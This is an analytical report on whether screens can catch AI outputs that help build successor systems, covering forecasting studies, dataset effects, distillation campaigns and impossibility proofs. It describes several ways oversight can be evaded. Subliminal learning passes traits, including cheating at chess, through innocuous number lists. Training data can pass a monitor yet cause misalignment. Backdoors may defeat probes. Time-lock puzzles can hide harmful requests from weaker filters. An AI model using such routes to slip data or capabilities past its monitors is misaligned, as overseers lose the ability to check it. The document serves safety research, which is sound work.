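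For the human comparison, Wen and colleagues recruited 25 natural language processing researchers and gave them 45 pairs in their own specialities. Five experts judged each pair, spending about nine minutes each, and their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, about the same as chance. Taking only the best expert on each topic raised the figure to 60%, but this is inflated because Wen and colleagues picked those experts by their scores on the same pairs.

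Untuned models did no better than chance, even with a tool for searching earlier papers. Wen and colleagues then trained GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs. The tuned system was right on 64.4% of the experts' 45 pairs, 77% of the full test set of 1,585 pairs, and 63.6% of a small set of unpublished ideas.

The comparison with experts is limited evidence because it covers only 45 pairs. The gap between 48.9% and 64.4% is seven pairs, and the margin of error on the experts' score runs from about 34% to 64%. The pairs were also chosen to be difficult. Still, if specialists could reliably tell which idea would work, they would have scored much higher.

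Later studies with other data give similar results. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a small model of 8 billion parameters to 77.1% accuracy, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without special training. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) covers 18,438 pairs of complete machine-learning solutions. DeepSeek-V3.2 chose the better solution 61.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 did so 58.8% of the time. Always choosing the more complex solution was right 50.8% of the time.

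Conference reviewers have an easier task in one respect, because the papers they read include the results. In 2014, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two independent committees judge the same sample of submissions. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed about 43 of 166 papers, and that each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a repeat in 2021 with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23% of them, compared with the 35% expected from random decisions at the same acceptance rate. About half of the accepted papers would again have changed if the other committee had decided.

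This limits how accurate the committees could have been. Suppose a fixed set of papers deserved acceptance, and each committee accepted that same number of papers. If each committee had been right about 90% of its choices, the two would have shared at least 80% of them. Since they shared only about half, they can't have been right about more than roughly 75% on average.

The committees agreed least about which papers were best. In 2021, one committee picked 29 of the duplicated papers for special presentations and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Cortes and Lawrence also looked up how often the 2014 papers had been cited seven years later. They found no significant correlation between citations and reviewers' scores for accepted papers, but they did find one for rejected papers. They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying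 good ones.

Conference reviewers judge novelty and clarity as well as performance, so these experiments are only indirect evidence about whether reviewers can forecast capability. But a screen for successor systems would be meant to catch unusually powerful designs, and that task resembles the one reviewers did worst.

### What newer models can forecast

The most recent studies have models predict a number instead of choosing between two ideas, which is closer to what a screen would need. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) gave five leading models a working program, its score, a proposed change and the exact edits to the code, and asked them to predict the new score. The programs solved eight small machine-learning problems, such as recognising dog breeds and flagging toxic comments.

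The best forecaster, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction of the change right for 82% of the ideas. Its forecasts accounted for about half of the variation in the real outcomes (R² = 0.49), though R² ranged from 0.94 on toxic comments to 0.39 on dog breeds. In one dog-breed example, Opus 5.5 predicted that changing the settings of an early classifier would lower the result by 1.3 standard deviations, but the change raised it by one standard deviation.

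Every model underestimated large changes. This is a serious problem for a screen, because the artifacts that matter most have unusually large effects and would tend to receive scores that are too low. The underestimates aren't necessarily a fault in the models, since an uncertain forecaster has good reason to avoid extreme predictions. Bansal and colleagues conclude that forecasts can help decide which experiments to run first but "cannot yet replace running the experiments."

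Forecasts improve when the model is given results from similar experiments. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, assembled 2,653 records of experiments on training and running language models that took about 172,000 H100 hours. Without any records, Claude Opus 5's rankings of proposed changes had an average correlation of 0.51 with their true order. With records from the same set-up, the correlation rose to 0.77. In a separate test on new set-ups, records from other set-ups raised it from 0.63 to 0.73. On one set-up, asking the model to reason harder added only 0.04.

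The same study shows why a list of good and bad techniques wouldn't be enough. Variants of an optimizer called Muon had mostly improved models in other set-ups, so a simple statistical method predicted that one variant would also improve a set-up called Nanochat. Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made it worse. Opus 5 predicted this result almost exactly without any records, presumably because it could read the existing recipe. A screen wouldn't have that context if a user asked only for the optimizer.

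Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) report an even stronger result in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*. They trained 72 small language models, half of them with a code change that froze part of the network early in training. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 the first fifth of each run, which ended before the change took effect, along with the run's settings and a description. Both models identified the better run in all 36 pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that the change would raise the loss by 0.098, and the measured increase was 0.116.

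This shows that a model can sometimes foresee an effect from a description alone. But all 36 pairs tested the same change, under different settings and random starts, so the result is closer to one correct judgement than to 36. On a broader set of public runs, the forecasters did well with smooth loss curves but much worse with reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards. No method reliably identified runs that would fail.

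A perfect forecaster would still make some errors, because the same experiment doesn't give the same result twice. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) repeated 24 experiments nine times each to estimate this noise. They also had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from descriptions and earlier results. The best models had closed half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the last score and the highest accuracy the noise allows. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap by October 2030.

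Models do better when they can run experiments. In the main part of the study, a model or a human expert proposed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model or expert used the results to plan the next ones, with up to 40 hours on one H100. Opus 5.5 matched the best experts' scores with 2.3 times less computation. There is less evidence that models can choose good experiments in advance. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, had six leading models propose and rank experiments based on recent papers, and could not show that the models' top-ranked experiments were better than the ones they wrote first.

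### Designers train their own candidates

AI systems that design architectures are a useful comparison, since they work toward a specified goal and are meant to avoid wasted runs. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, describe ASI-Arch, which searched for new forms of linear attention, a replacement for the mechanism a transformer uses to relate each word to the others that needs less computation. ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments and found 105 architectures that Xu and colleagues count as state of the art, about one in 17. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) gives the same totals for its architecture search, with DeltaNet, an existing design, as the standard to beat. The ASI-Evolve researchers then chose five of the 105 for testing at larger scale.

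In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026) use a language model and a conventional search program in turn. The language model proposes architectures with their training settings, the system trains each one on a shortened schedule, and the model receives the scores before proposing more. The model then breaks the best design into interchangeable parts, and the search program looks for better combinations. The system tries up to 320 candidates in total.

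It also trains the eight leading candidates in full at the end of each stage and compares them again, rather than relying on the shortened runs to pick the winner. The resulting designs beat published ones on 11 of 17 tasks. On two tasks, though, the second stage produced nothing better than the design it had started from, despite the extra training.

A more recent system uses stronger models and still works this way. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), 16 researcher agents running on GPT-6 Astra search among models of about 150 million parameters for 80 rounds. The team then scales the best candidate up to 1.3 billion parameters.

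These designers are trying to rank close competitors, while a screen only has to tell a powerful design from an ordinary one. That should be easier, but mainly when the powerful design resembles something the reviewer knows. If the designers could have recognised the best one in 17 by reading, they could have skipped most of their experiments.

### Known methods and new ones

A reviewer can reliably recognise a copy of a published design. If an output contains a full recipe for a large transformer, with a known architecture, a standard optimizer and trillions of words of varied text, an expert or a good classifier can match it to published models. If the recipe also gives the size of the model and the amount of data, the reviewer can estimate its loss from measured scaling laws and its abilities from those of similar models. The reviewer may still recognise the recipe if its variables are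 renamed and its files rearranged, because the methods would be the same. Reviewers can also reject some designs that plainly won't work, and predict whether many ordinary changes would make a model better or worse.

Reviewers can't reliably tell how much a new architecture will add, how several changes will interact, or whether a design that looks mediocre at small scale will overtake the others at large scale. Zhao and colleagues similarly distinguish components that the public record covers well from designs that nobody has run, for which a forecaster can't rely on recall. To find out how capable an untried design is, someone has to train it, usually at several sizes and with careful tuning. A screen could do some of this training before releasing an answer, but that would require far more resources than reading the answer. These are limits of present knowledge, separate from the formal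 limits on what anyone can learn by inspecting a program.

Reviewers are therefore usually best at judging outputs that copy published methods, which matter least because the user could have found them elsewhere. The exception is a method that a leading company keeps secret. The company's own reviewers could recognise a copy that outsiders would take for another untested idea, and blocking it would deny the user something they couldn't easily get. But the company would have to give the reviewers or the classifier a description of its secrets.

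## Can a dataset be screened for what it will teach?

Datasets are harder to judge than designs because what a model learns from a dataset depends on what it already knows and what else it is trained on, and a reviewer can't learn either from the dataset itself. A thousand solved algebra problems will do nothing for a model that hasn't learned to read and little for one that can already solve them, but they may greatly help a model in between. The reviewer may also find no single example to object to, since the effect comes from all the examples combined.

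### A thousand worked solutions

Size is a poor guide to what a dataset will teach, because a very small one can be potent. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to make a language model reason better. They gathered 59,029 questions, most of them mathematical, and had one of Google's Gemini models write out its reasoning and an answer for each. They then cut the collection to 1,000. They first removed badly formatted entries and questions that either of two Qwen models from Alibaba could solve. From the remainder, they chose questions across 50 fields, favouring those that had needed long reasoning.

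They used these solutions to fine-tune the larger, 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. (Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a small dataset.) The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips and used roughly a thousandth of the 10^22 operations at which MIRI's draft treaty would start monitoring. They also tested a way to make the model reason for longer. Whenever the model was about to end its reasoning, their software blocked the ending and inserted the word "Wait".

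| Test | Before | After training on 1,000 solutions | With longer thinking as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30 competition problems) | 26.7% | 50.0% | 56.7% |
| MATH500 (500 competition problems) | 84.0% | 92.6% | 93.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (198 PhD-level science questions) | 49.0% | 56.6% | 59.6% |

The gain on AIME from training alone is only seven problems, so those percentages are rough. The model also made fewer than half as many mistakes on MATH500, however. It overtook o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, on both mathematics tests but still scored well below it on the science questions.

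Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on a thousand examples only activated an ability to reason that the model already had. Its original training covered trillions of tokens, which probably included a great deal of reasoning. Two of their results fit this explanation. Their grader accepted only 53.6% of the thousand solutions, so the model can't have depended on seeing correct answers. And training on all 59,000 solutions, rather than a thousand, raised the AIME score by just one problem.

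The choice of examples mattered more than their number. Training on a thousand solutions picked at random raised the model's AIME score from 26.7% to 36.7%, training on a thousand picked only for variety left it unchanged, and training on another set nearly doubled it. All these sets contain the same kind of solution from the same Gemini model, so a reviewer reading through them would have trouble telling which one produced the largest gain.

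A reviewer could test such a dataset by training a model on it instead of reading it, since the training run took only about seven H100-hours, much less compute than trying out a new architecture. But the reviewer would have to guess which model the customer planned to train. Muennighoff and colleagues selected questions that the model they were training got wrong, and a much weaker or much stronger model trained on the same set might show no gain.

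### Numbers that pass on a preference

The solutions in s1 at least concern the skill that they improved. A dataset can also teach something that none of its entries is about. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the basic experiment, which has five steps:

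1. The researchers turn an ordinary model into a teacher by giving it a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before every conversation. The prompt tells the model, for instance, that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time.
2. They show the teacher short lists of numbers and ask it to continue each one with up to ten more.
3. They throw away any reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
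4. They fine-tune a student on these lists. The student is a fresh copy of the ordinary model and never sees the instruction about owls.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal. For comparison, they ask a control student, which trained on lists from the same model without the instruction.

The student often names the teacher's favourite more than the control does, and the difference can be very large. In a version with politicians, the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student of a teacher prompted to prefer Trump named him in about 78%.

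A filter for references to the trait can't prevent this, since the lists contain no words. Van der Weijden and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's lists from the control lists. Given a random list of each kind, it scored the teacher's higher 53% of the time (an AUC of 0.53), compared with 50% for guessing. The preference generally passed more strongly when they restricted the teacher to single digits, even though this should have left less room for a hidden signal.

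The whole dataset may still reveal more than any one list. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) made artificial lists in which each number appeared about as often as in the teacher's lists but was otherwise random. These lists passed on 40% to 92% as much of the preference as the real ones in the small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% as much in the somewhat larger OLMo models. So part of the signal is in how often each number appears, which a reviewer with thousands of lists could measure. The reviewer would also need lists from the same model without the trait, and would learn only that the two sources differ. The reviewer would still have to train a student to find out that the difference is a preference for pandas.

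### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. If a teacher and a student start from the same parameters and the teacher then changes slightly, a small training step on the teacher's outputs will usually move the student closer to the teacher and can't move it further away, whatever those outputs are about.

A simplified version of the argument is short. Let Δ_T be the small change in parameters that turned the starting model into the teacher, and let J record how much each output changes when each parameter changes. On any prompt, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ_T. A training step of size η that reduces the squared difference changes the student's parameters by

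Δ_S = η·JᵀJ·Δ_T

To see whether the student moves in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes together:

Δ_S · Δ_T = η·‖J·Δ_T‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves the opposite way. The prompts affect J, but the result holds whether they are about numbers or owls. If the two models start from different parameters, their outputs also differ for many unrelated reasons, and the argument fails.

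The theorem has limits even when the models match. It gives the direction of the movement but not its size, so the movement towards the teacher could be tiny. It also assumes that the teacher's parameters have changed. A system prompt doesn't change them, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the version with the prompted teacher.

Experiments mostly indicate that a shared starting point matters. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of three animal preferences between a Qwen model and an OLMo model, in either direction. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports weak transfer between different models. Two students trained on the same million lists of numbers from a Qwen model that preferred cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. The student built on Meta's Llama did so in a few percent, compared with none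 of 1,000 answers before training.

Tang and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison, using Pythia models that differed only in their random starting parameters, the order of their training data, or both. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than every control, and the median gain among those students was 35 percentage points. When the starting parameters and data order both differed, 19% of students beat every control, with a median gain of 0.8 points. The effect can therefore occur without a shared starting point, but it is then usually very small.

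The effect is also fragile. Most of these experiments use LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that leaves the model's own parameters fixed and trains a small number of added ones. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect depends on the prompt and on how many parameters LoRA adds. One of their students named the wolf 50.4% of the time with the system prompt from its training, but 12.9% of the time without it. They also found that the effect disappears when training adjusts the whole model, although Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they trained every parameter of a model with only 160 million. Ministral, one of the three models that van der Weijden and colleagues tested, showed almost no effect.

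### Preferences, skills and general capability

The original experiments showed a student model picking up traits from its teacher, such as a favourite animal or a tendency to misbehave. They didn't show the student becoming more capable in general, which is what a screen for successor systems is meant to prevent.

Later work has extended the effect to narrow skills. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count how often a letter occurs in a string of words, reaching 95.2% accuracy. They had it answer unrelated everyday requests, removed anything that mentioned letters or spelling, and kept 11,000 of the remaining answers. When a student was trained on these answers, its counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. In an earlier version of the experiment, a control student trained on answers from the untrained model stayed at 26.6%.

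The second, more artificial skill was predicting the outputs of a small, randomly generated neural network, which no model could have met before. The teacher's predictions accounted for 92% of the variation in those outputs, and the student's for 38%. The student learned this skill only when it trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next words or word fragments. When it trained on the words the teacher wrote, it learned the format of the answers but nothing useful about the network. A screen that releases text but withholds these probabilities would have blocked this skill, but not the letter counting.

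In every experiment the student remained worse than its teacher, and the skills were very narrow. A student with a different base model got no better at counting letters, scoring 9.8% before training and 9.5% after. Customers of a company that keeps its parameters secret can't start from the same model, unless the company lets them fine-tune it. For them, subliminal learning is a weak way to acquire abilities. Subliminal learning matters more to a developer that uses one version of a model to write training data for the next, because both versions may share a starting point. The developer could then pass on traits that nobody noticed in the first version. For example, Dubiński and colleagues found that students trained on number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of chess games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

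### Forecasting what a dataset will do

If reading single examples doesn't work, a reviewer might read the whole dataset and forecast its effect. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee et al., 2026) tested this for misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what a model's developers intended. Each of the 5,000 or so questions names a model, a dataset and a kind of misbehaviour, such as deception or flattery. The forecaster predicts whether fine-tuning the model on the dataset would make that misbehaviour significantly more common.

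Leading models did about as well as guessing when Chen and colleagues simply asked them. On a test set with equal numbers of yes and no answers, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%.

A more elaborate method did better. An AI agent searches the dataset for patterns that could corrupt a model and writes a report. A language model then scores how strongly and how broadly the data encourages misbehaviour. A simple formula combines these scores with how often this kind of misbehaviour appeared after earlier training runs and how often the model already behaves that way. The method was right 69.7% of the time, and its AUC was 0.80, compared with 0.65 for the best directly prompted model. Chen and colleagues tested it on models stronger than any it had learned from, which a reviewer would also have to do.

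In the study, the choice of dataset explained more of the variation than the choice of model, which is some evidence against the idea that a dataset's effect depends mainly on the model trained on it. This isn't surprising, since the datasets ranged from harmless geography questions to collections that Chen and colleagues had designed to cause misbehaviour. The method also relies on finding signs of bad conduct in the text. Good mathematics solutions contain none, so forecasting a gain in ability from them would require a quite different kind of score.

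Forecasts of misbehaviour can fail as well. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a stress test at Anthropic, showed that training data can pass a monitor similar to those the company uses and still make a small research model misaligned. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that the same examples can have little effect in one training set and do harm in another. A screen covers only what the AI wrote, so it can't check the customer's other training data.

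### Distillation through ordinary answers

A customer can build a dataset for distillation without asking for one, by sending a system many questions and saving the answers. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Distillation is also a practical way to build a successor system, particularly for someone who already has a good base model and adds abilities from several sources. The answers can be about tax law or web design, so a screen that looks for architectures and training recipes would not catch any of them.

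The best-documented cases come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, in breach of its terms and regional restrictions. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot, and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies mainly sought material on reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which provides the rewards for reinforcement learning, and write out the reasoning behind finished answers. This written-out reasoning resembles the solutions in s1.

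In an example prompt from Anthropic, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Any business customer might write the same thing. The campaigns stood out because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations on such a prompt, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Some accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. The 16 million exchanges average fewer than 700 per account, which a busy customer could easily reach.

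Anthropic then used network addresses, request metadata and information from other companies to identify who was behind each campaign. Content played some part, since the company has classifiers for detecting distillation, including one kind that looks for attempts to extract reasoning. But most of the evidence it describes is about who was asking, how often and in what pattern, and a reviewer who saw only one answer would have had none of that evidence.

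This kind of detection can be slow. Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign while it was still active, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The published figures cover only the campaigns that Anthropic found, so nobody can calculate recall from them.

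According to Just Security, OpenAI similarly told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs. In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies that Anthropic had named. The joint advisory describes distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy, and warns that they spread their requests across several providers to avoid detection at any one of them. A single provider's records would then show only part of a campaign. Anthropic has started sharing technical indicators with other AI companies and cloud providers, which should help.

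In the summer of 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected later American claims about Moonshot's Kimi K3 model as baseless, in a statement CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The ministry also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Both sides agree that distillation is common and often legitimate. Lichtenberg (2026), reporting on the February accusations for Fortune, placed them in a long-running debate about where standard industry practice ends and fraud begins.

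Anthropic's evidence is detailed, but Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and in the same post it argues for keeping advanced chips out of China. It is also unclear how much the campaigns achieved. Anthropic attributes a significant part of the Chinese companies' progress to American models, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation has contributed to China's AI sector as a whole. The s1 results suggest that a distilled dataset can make a large difference, but also that much of the ability was already in the base model.

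A provider of a restricted system could look for the same patterns, and would probably catch large campaigns more reliably that way than by reading answers. Small collections would be much harder to notice. Muennighoff and colleagues trained on 1,000 answers. They first collected 59,000, but even that is less than half the number of exchanges in the smallest campaign Anthropic reported.

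## What can no filter do, even in principle?

The difficulties described so far are practical, and better forecasting models or more computing power could ease them. Computer scientists have also proved that some kinds of screening are impossible, however capable the reviewer is. Each proof relies on exact assumptions, so how much it matters for a real screen depends on how closely the screen matches them.

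### Rice's theorem

The broadest result comes from Henry Gordon Rice's 1951 doctoral dissertation. Rice proved that if some programs have a behaviour and others lack it, no procedure can always determine correctly whether an arbitrary program has it. Computer scientists call such a question undecidable. Behaviour here means what a program does when run, as opposed to how its code is worded. A reviewer can search a program's code for the word "transformer", but whether running the program would produce a system with a particular ability is a question about behaviour, so the theorem applies.

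The proof builds on Alan Turing's result from the 1930s that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If a reliable checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then loops forever if the checker predicts it will stop and stops if the checker predicts it will loop forever. The checker would be wrong either way, so it can't exist.

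Now suppose someone has a perfect screen for ability X, such as writing working software unaided. They could use it to build Turing's impossible checker:

1. Take any program P and ask whether it stops.
2. Take a training program T that is known to produce a system with ability X. (If no such program exists, the screen is trivial, because it can pass everything.)
3. Write a program Q that runs P, throws away whatever P produces, and then runs T.
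4. Give Q to the screen.

If P stops, Q then runs T and produces the system; otherwise, Q never reaches T. The screen's verdict on Q therefore shows whether P stops, and no procedure can determine that for every P.

Q must discard P's results because P might itself produce a system with ability X and then run forever, which would invalidate the inference. David Evans's *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* solves the same problem in a proof about viruses by redirecting everything P writes to temporary copies of files.

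Fred Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, had reached the result for viruses more directly. He imagined a program that runs the virus detector on itself and infects other programs only if the detector clears it. His definition of a virus also raised a version of the dual-use problem. He defined a virus as a program that modifies other programs to include a possibly altered copy of itself. A compiler, which turns source code into a program a computer can run, fits this definition whenever someone uses it to compile its own next version.

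Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied the same reasoning to advanced AI. They imagined a program that runs an arbitrary program and then harms people, so predicting the harm would mean predicting whether the arbitrary program stops. They also applied Rice's theorem to the property "display superintelligence" and concluded that people might not even know when a superintelligent machine had arrived. A screen for successor systems would have to detect a similar property. Alfonseca and colleagues accept, however, that approximate methods could make the error rate as small as anyone likes, though never zero.

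A similar result covers training recipes written in plain English rather than code. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) consider a recipient who carries out any instructions exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They prove that no procedure can decide, for every message, whether it would lead this recipient to a harmful action. They stress that the result applies to a person only if that person follows instructions in this way. A customer who turns a recipe into code and runs it comes fairly close, but has limited time and memory.

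### What the theorem leaves open

Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk thought that press coverage had concluded too much from the argument that superintelligence cannot be contained. Their *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers check particular ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but we can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Programmers can also write code that is easier to verify.

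This reply is only partly reassuring for a screen, because the operator doesn't choose which programs users request. But the proof depends on unusual programs like Q, which might run forever, whereas nearly all real training programs stop after a set number of steps. Amer and colleagues note that if a reviewer can calculate a limit on a program's running time from its text, the reviewer can determine what it does by running it. An operator with a test for ability X can therefore screen ordinary training code exactly, by training the system and testing it.

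The obstacle is that checking a single large recipe could take weeks of training. The operator would also have to build the successor system to decide whether to let the customer build it.

Limits on length and memory help even less. If answers can't exceed a certain length, there are finitely many of them, and a table listing the right verdict for each would be an exact screen. But someone would have to fill in the table, and Amer and colleagues show that no single algorithm can do so for every length limit. Evans makes a similar point about memory. A real computer has finitely many possible states, so a reviewer could run a program until it either stopped or repeated a state, which would mean it loops forever. But a computer with only 16 kilobytes of memory has 2^131,072 possible states, a number with more than 39,000 digits.

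The operator could instead release only programs of an approved form. This can make exact checking possible if the form limits what the programs can compute, for instance by capping the number of steps. Restricting only the code's layout does not help.

The operator could also let the screen block anything it can't clear. A screen that blocks everything stops every dangerous output, but it loses all the harmless ones too. Amer and colleagues prove that if it is undecidable whether an output is dangerous, and the AI can produce any text, then every screen that stops all the dangerous outputs also blocks infinitely many harmless ones. The loss is smaller than it may seem, because nobody will ever request most of those texts. They also show that for any fixed pattern of use, some screen stops every dangerous output and wrongly blocks a harmless one less than, say, once in a million answers.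 A finite list of outputs covers all but a millionth of the use, and the screen releases the harmless entries on that list and blocks everything else. Rice's theorem is therefore compatible with an excellent screen, but building one this way requires knowing which entries are harmless, and the proof gives no way to find out.

An exact check is possible for some actions. Amer and colleagues describe a monitor that checks each action a running program is about to take and can stop it, so the monitor never has to predict what the program will do. An output screen can't avoid prediction, because it must decide whether to block a text before anyone has used it.

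### Hiding what a program does

A program's text can also be hard to understand because someone has obfuscated it, which means rewriting it so that it does the same thing but people can't make sense of the code. In 2001, Boaz Barak and colleagues studied an ideal form of obfuscation called a virtual black box. Someone who has the obfuscated code learns nothing that they couldn't have learned by running the program on inputs of their choice.

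Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can scramble every program so that its code reveals no more than running it would. A simplified version of their counterexample is a program that contains a password, a reply and a secret. Given the password, the program returns the reply. Given another program, it runs that program on the password and reveals the secret if the result is the reply. Someone who can only run the program would have to guess the password or the reply to get the secret. But someone who has the code, however scrambled, can enter that code into the program itself. The scrambled code still returns the reply when given the password, so the program reveals its secret.

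The proof shows that no method can perfectly disguise every program, which may encourage reviewers. But its counterexamples are contrived, and it leaves open whether people can disguise more ordinary programs. Someone who extracts one secret from a program may also still understand little of how it works.

Barak and colleagues also defined a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size always give the same results, nobody with a realistic amount of computing power should be able to tell which one was obfuscated. Cryptographers proposed the first candidate method in 2013. This kind of obfuscation could hide which algorithm a program uses, provided that another program of the same size gets the same results in a different way. It wouldn't hide the results, because a reviewer could still run the program.

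Both findings are about what deliberate disguise can achieve, not how hard real machine-learning code is to read. Programmers have to maintain most machine-learning code, so they don't disguise it. An early implementation of indistinguishability obfuscation turned a circuit of 16 logic gates into 31 gigabytes, which any reviewer would notice. Even a reviewer who understands every line of a training program may not know what the trained model will be able to do.

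The theory is more relevant if an AI might conceal things inside a model or program it builds. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) cites a proof by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and colleagues about backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a secret input. The proof shows that if indistinguishability obfuscation exists, no defence can protect certain broad classes of programs against backdoors. It assumes that an attacker builds the backdoor deliberately. The paper also raises the objection that "SGD is not a cryptographer", meaning that stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, is unlikely to invent advanced cryptography by accident. It responds that ordinary safety training might play the attacker's part without anyone intending it, but this is only a hypothesis.

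### Filters with less computing power than the model

A filter could also fail because it has less computing time than the model it checks. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves this for filters on requests and proves a different result for filters on answers. Its main results assume that time-lock puzzles exist, which are puzzles that someone can make quickly but that take everyone else a set amount of time to solve, even with many processors.

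The standard example asks for the remainder when r^(2^t) is divided by n, where n is the product of two secret primes, p and q. Without the primes, the only known way to get the answer is to square r, take the remainder, and repeat this t times. The puzzle's maker can use the primes as a shortcut:

e = remainder of 2^t after division by (p − 1)(q − 1)

answer = remainder of r^e after division by n

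For instance, let p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, so that n = 77. A solver squares ten times and gets 16. The maker divides 2^10, or 1,024, by 60, gets a remainder of 4, and calculates 2^4 = 16 straight away. With much larger primes and a much larger t, the maker still needs only a moment, but the solver could need hours or years. Cryptographers generally assume that solvers have no shortcut, but nobody has proved it.

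Ball and colleagues first consider a filter that reads each request before it reaches a model that its users don't trust. The filter's developers can test the model while they train the filter, but they can't look inside the model. For any sufficiently varied source of harmless requests, Ball and colleagues prove that there could be a model and a source of harmful requests such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful requests from the harmless ones. The harmful requests contain instructions locked in a puzzle, which the model has time to solve and the filter doesn't. The result extends to filters with any realistic amount of computing power, but only if the model cooperates with the user, for instance by sharing a secret key.

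They think a filter weaker than the model is the natural case to study. If the filter were as powerful as the model, its owner could use it in the model's place, and would then have to worry about whether the filter was safe.

Their result for answers holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. They prove that for every model there could be another, about equally fast, with harmful answers that no efficient filter can tell apart from the original's. The proof depends on an unusual definition of harm. A "harmfulness oracle" represents the outside world and gives every answer a score, and neither the model nor the filter has access to it. In the proof, an answer is harmful if it contains a puzzle with a harmful solution, and solving the puzzle takes exponentially longer than running the model. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) explains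 that the oracle is kept separate because it would itself be a filter if anyone could compute its verdicts.

This result applies poorly to successor systems because the customer must be able to use the artifact. If the customer can unlock it on an ordinary computer, so can a screen with the same information and computing power. A customer with a secret key or more time would have an advantage over the screen.

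A screen may have a few seconds to judge an output, while a customer usually has more time and can spend a month training a model. Training is a little like a time-lock puzzle, because the outcome normally becomes clear only after a long computation. But nobody has proved that training has no shortcut, and the forecasting studies suggest that partial shortcuts exist. The comparison is therefore more convincing for new designs than for familiar ones.

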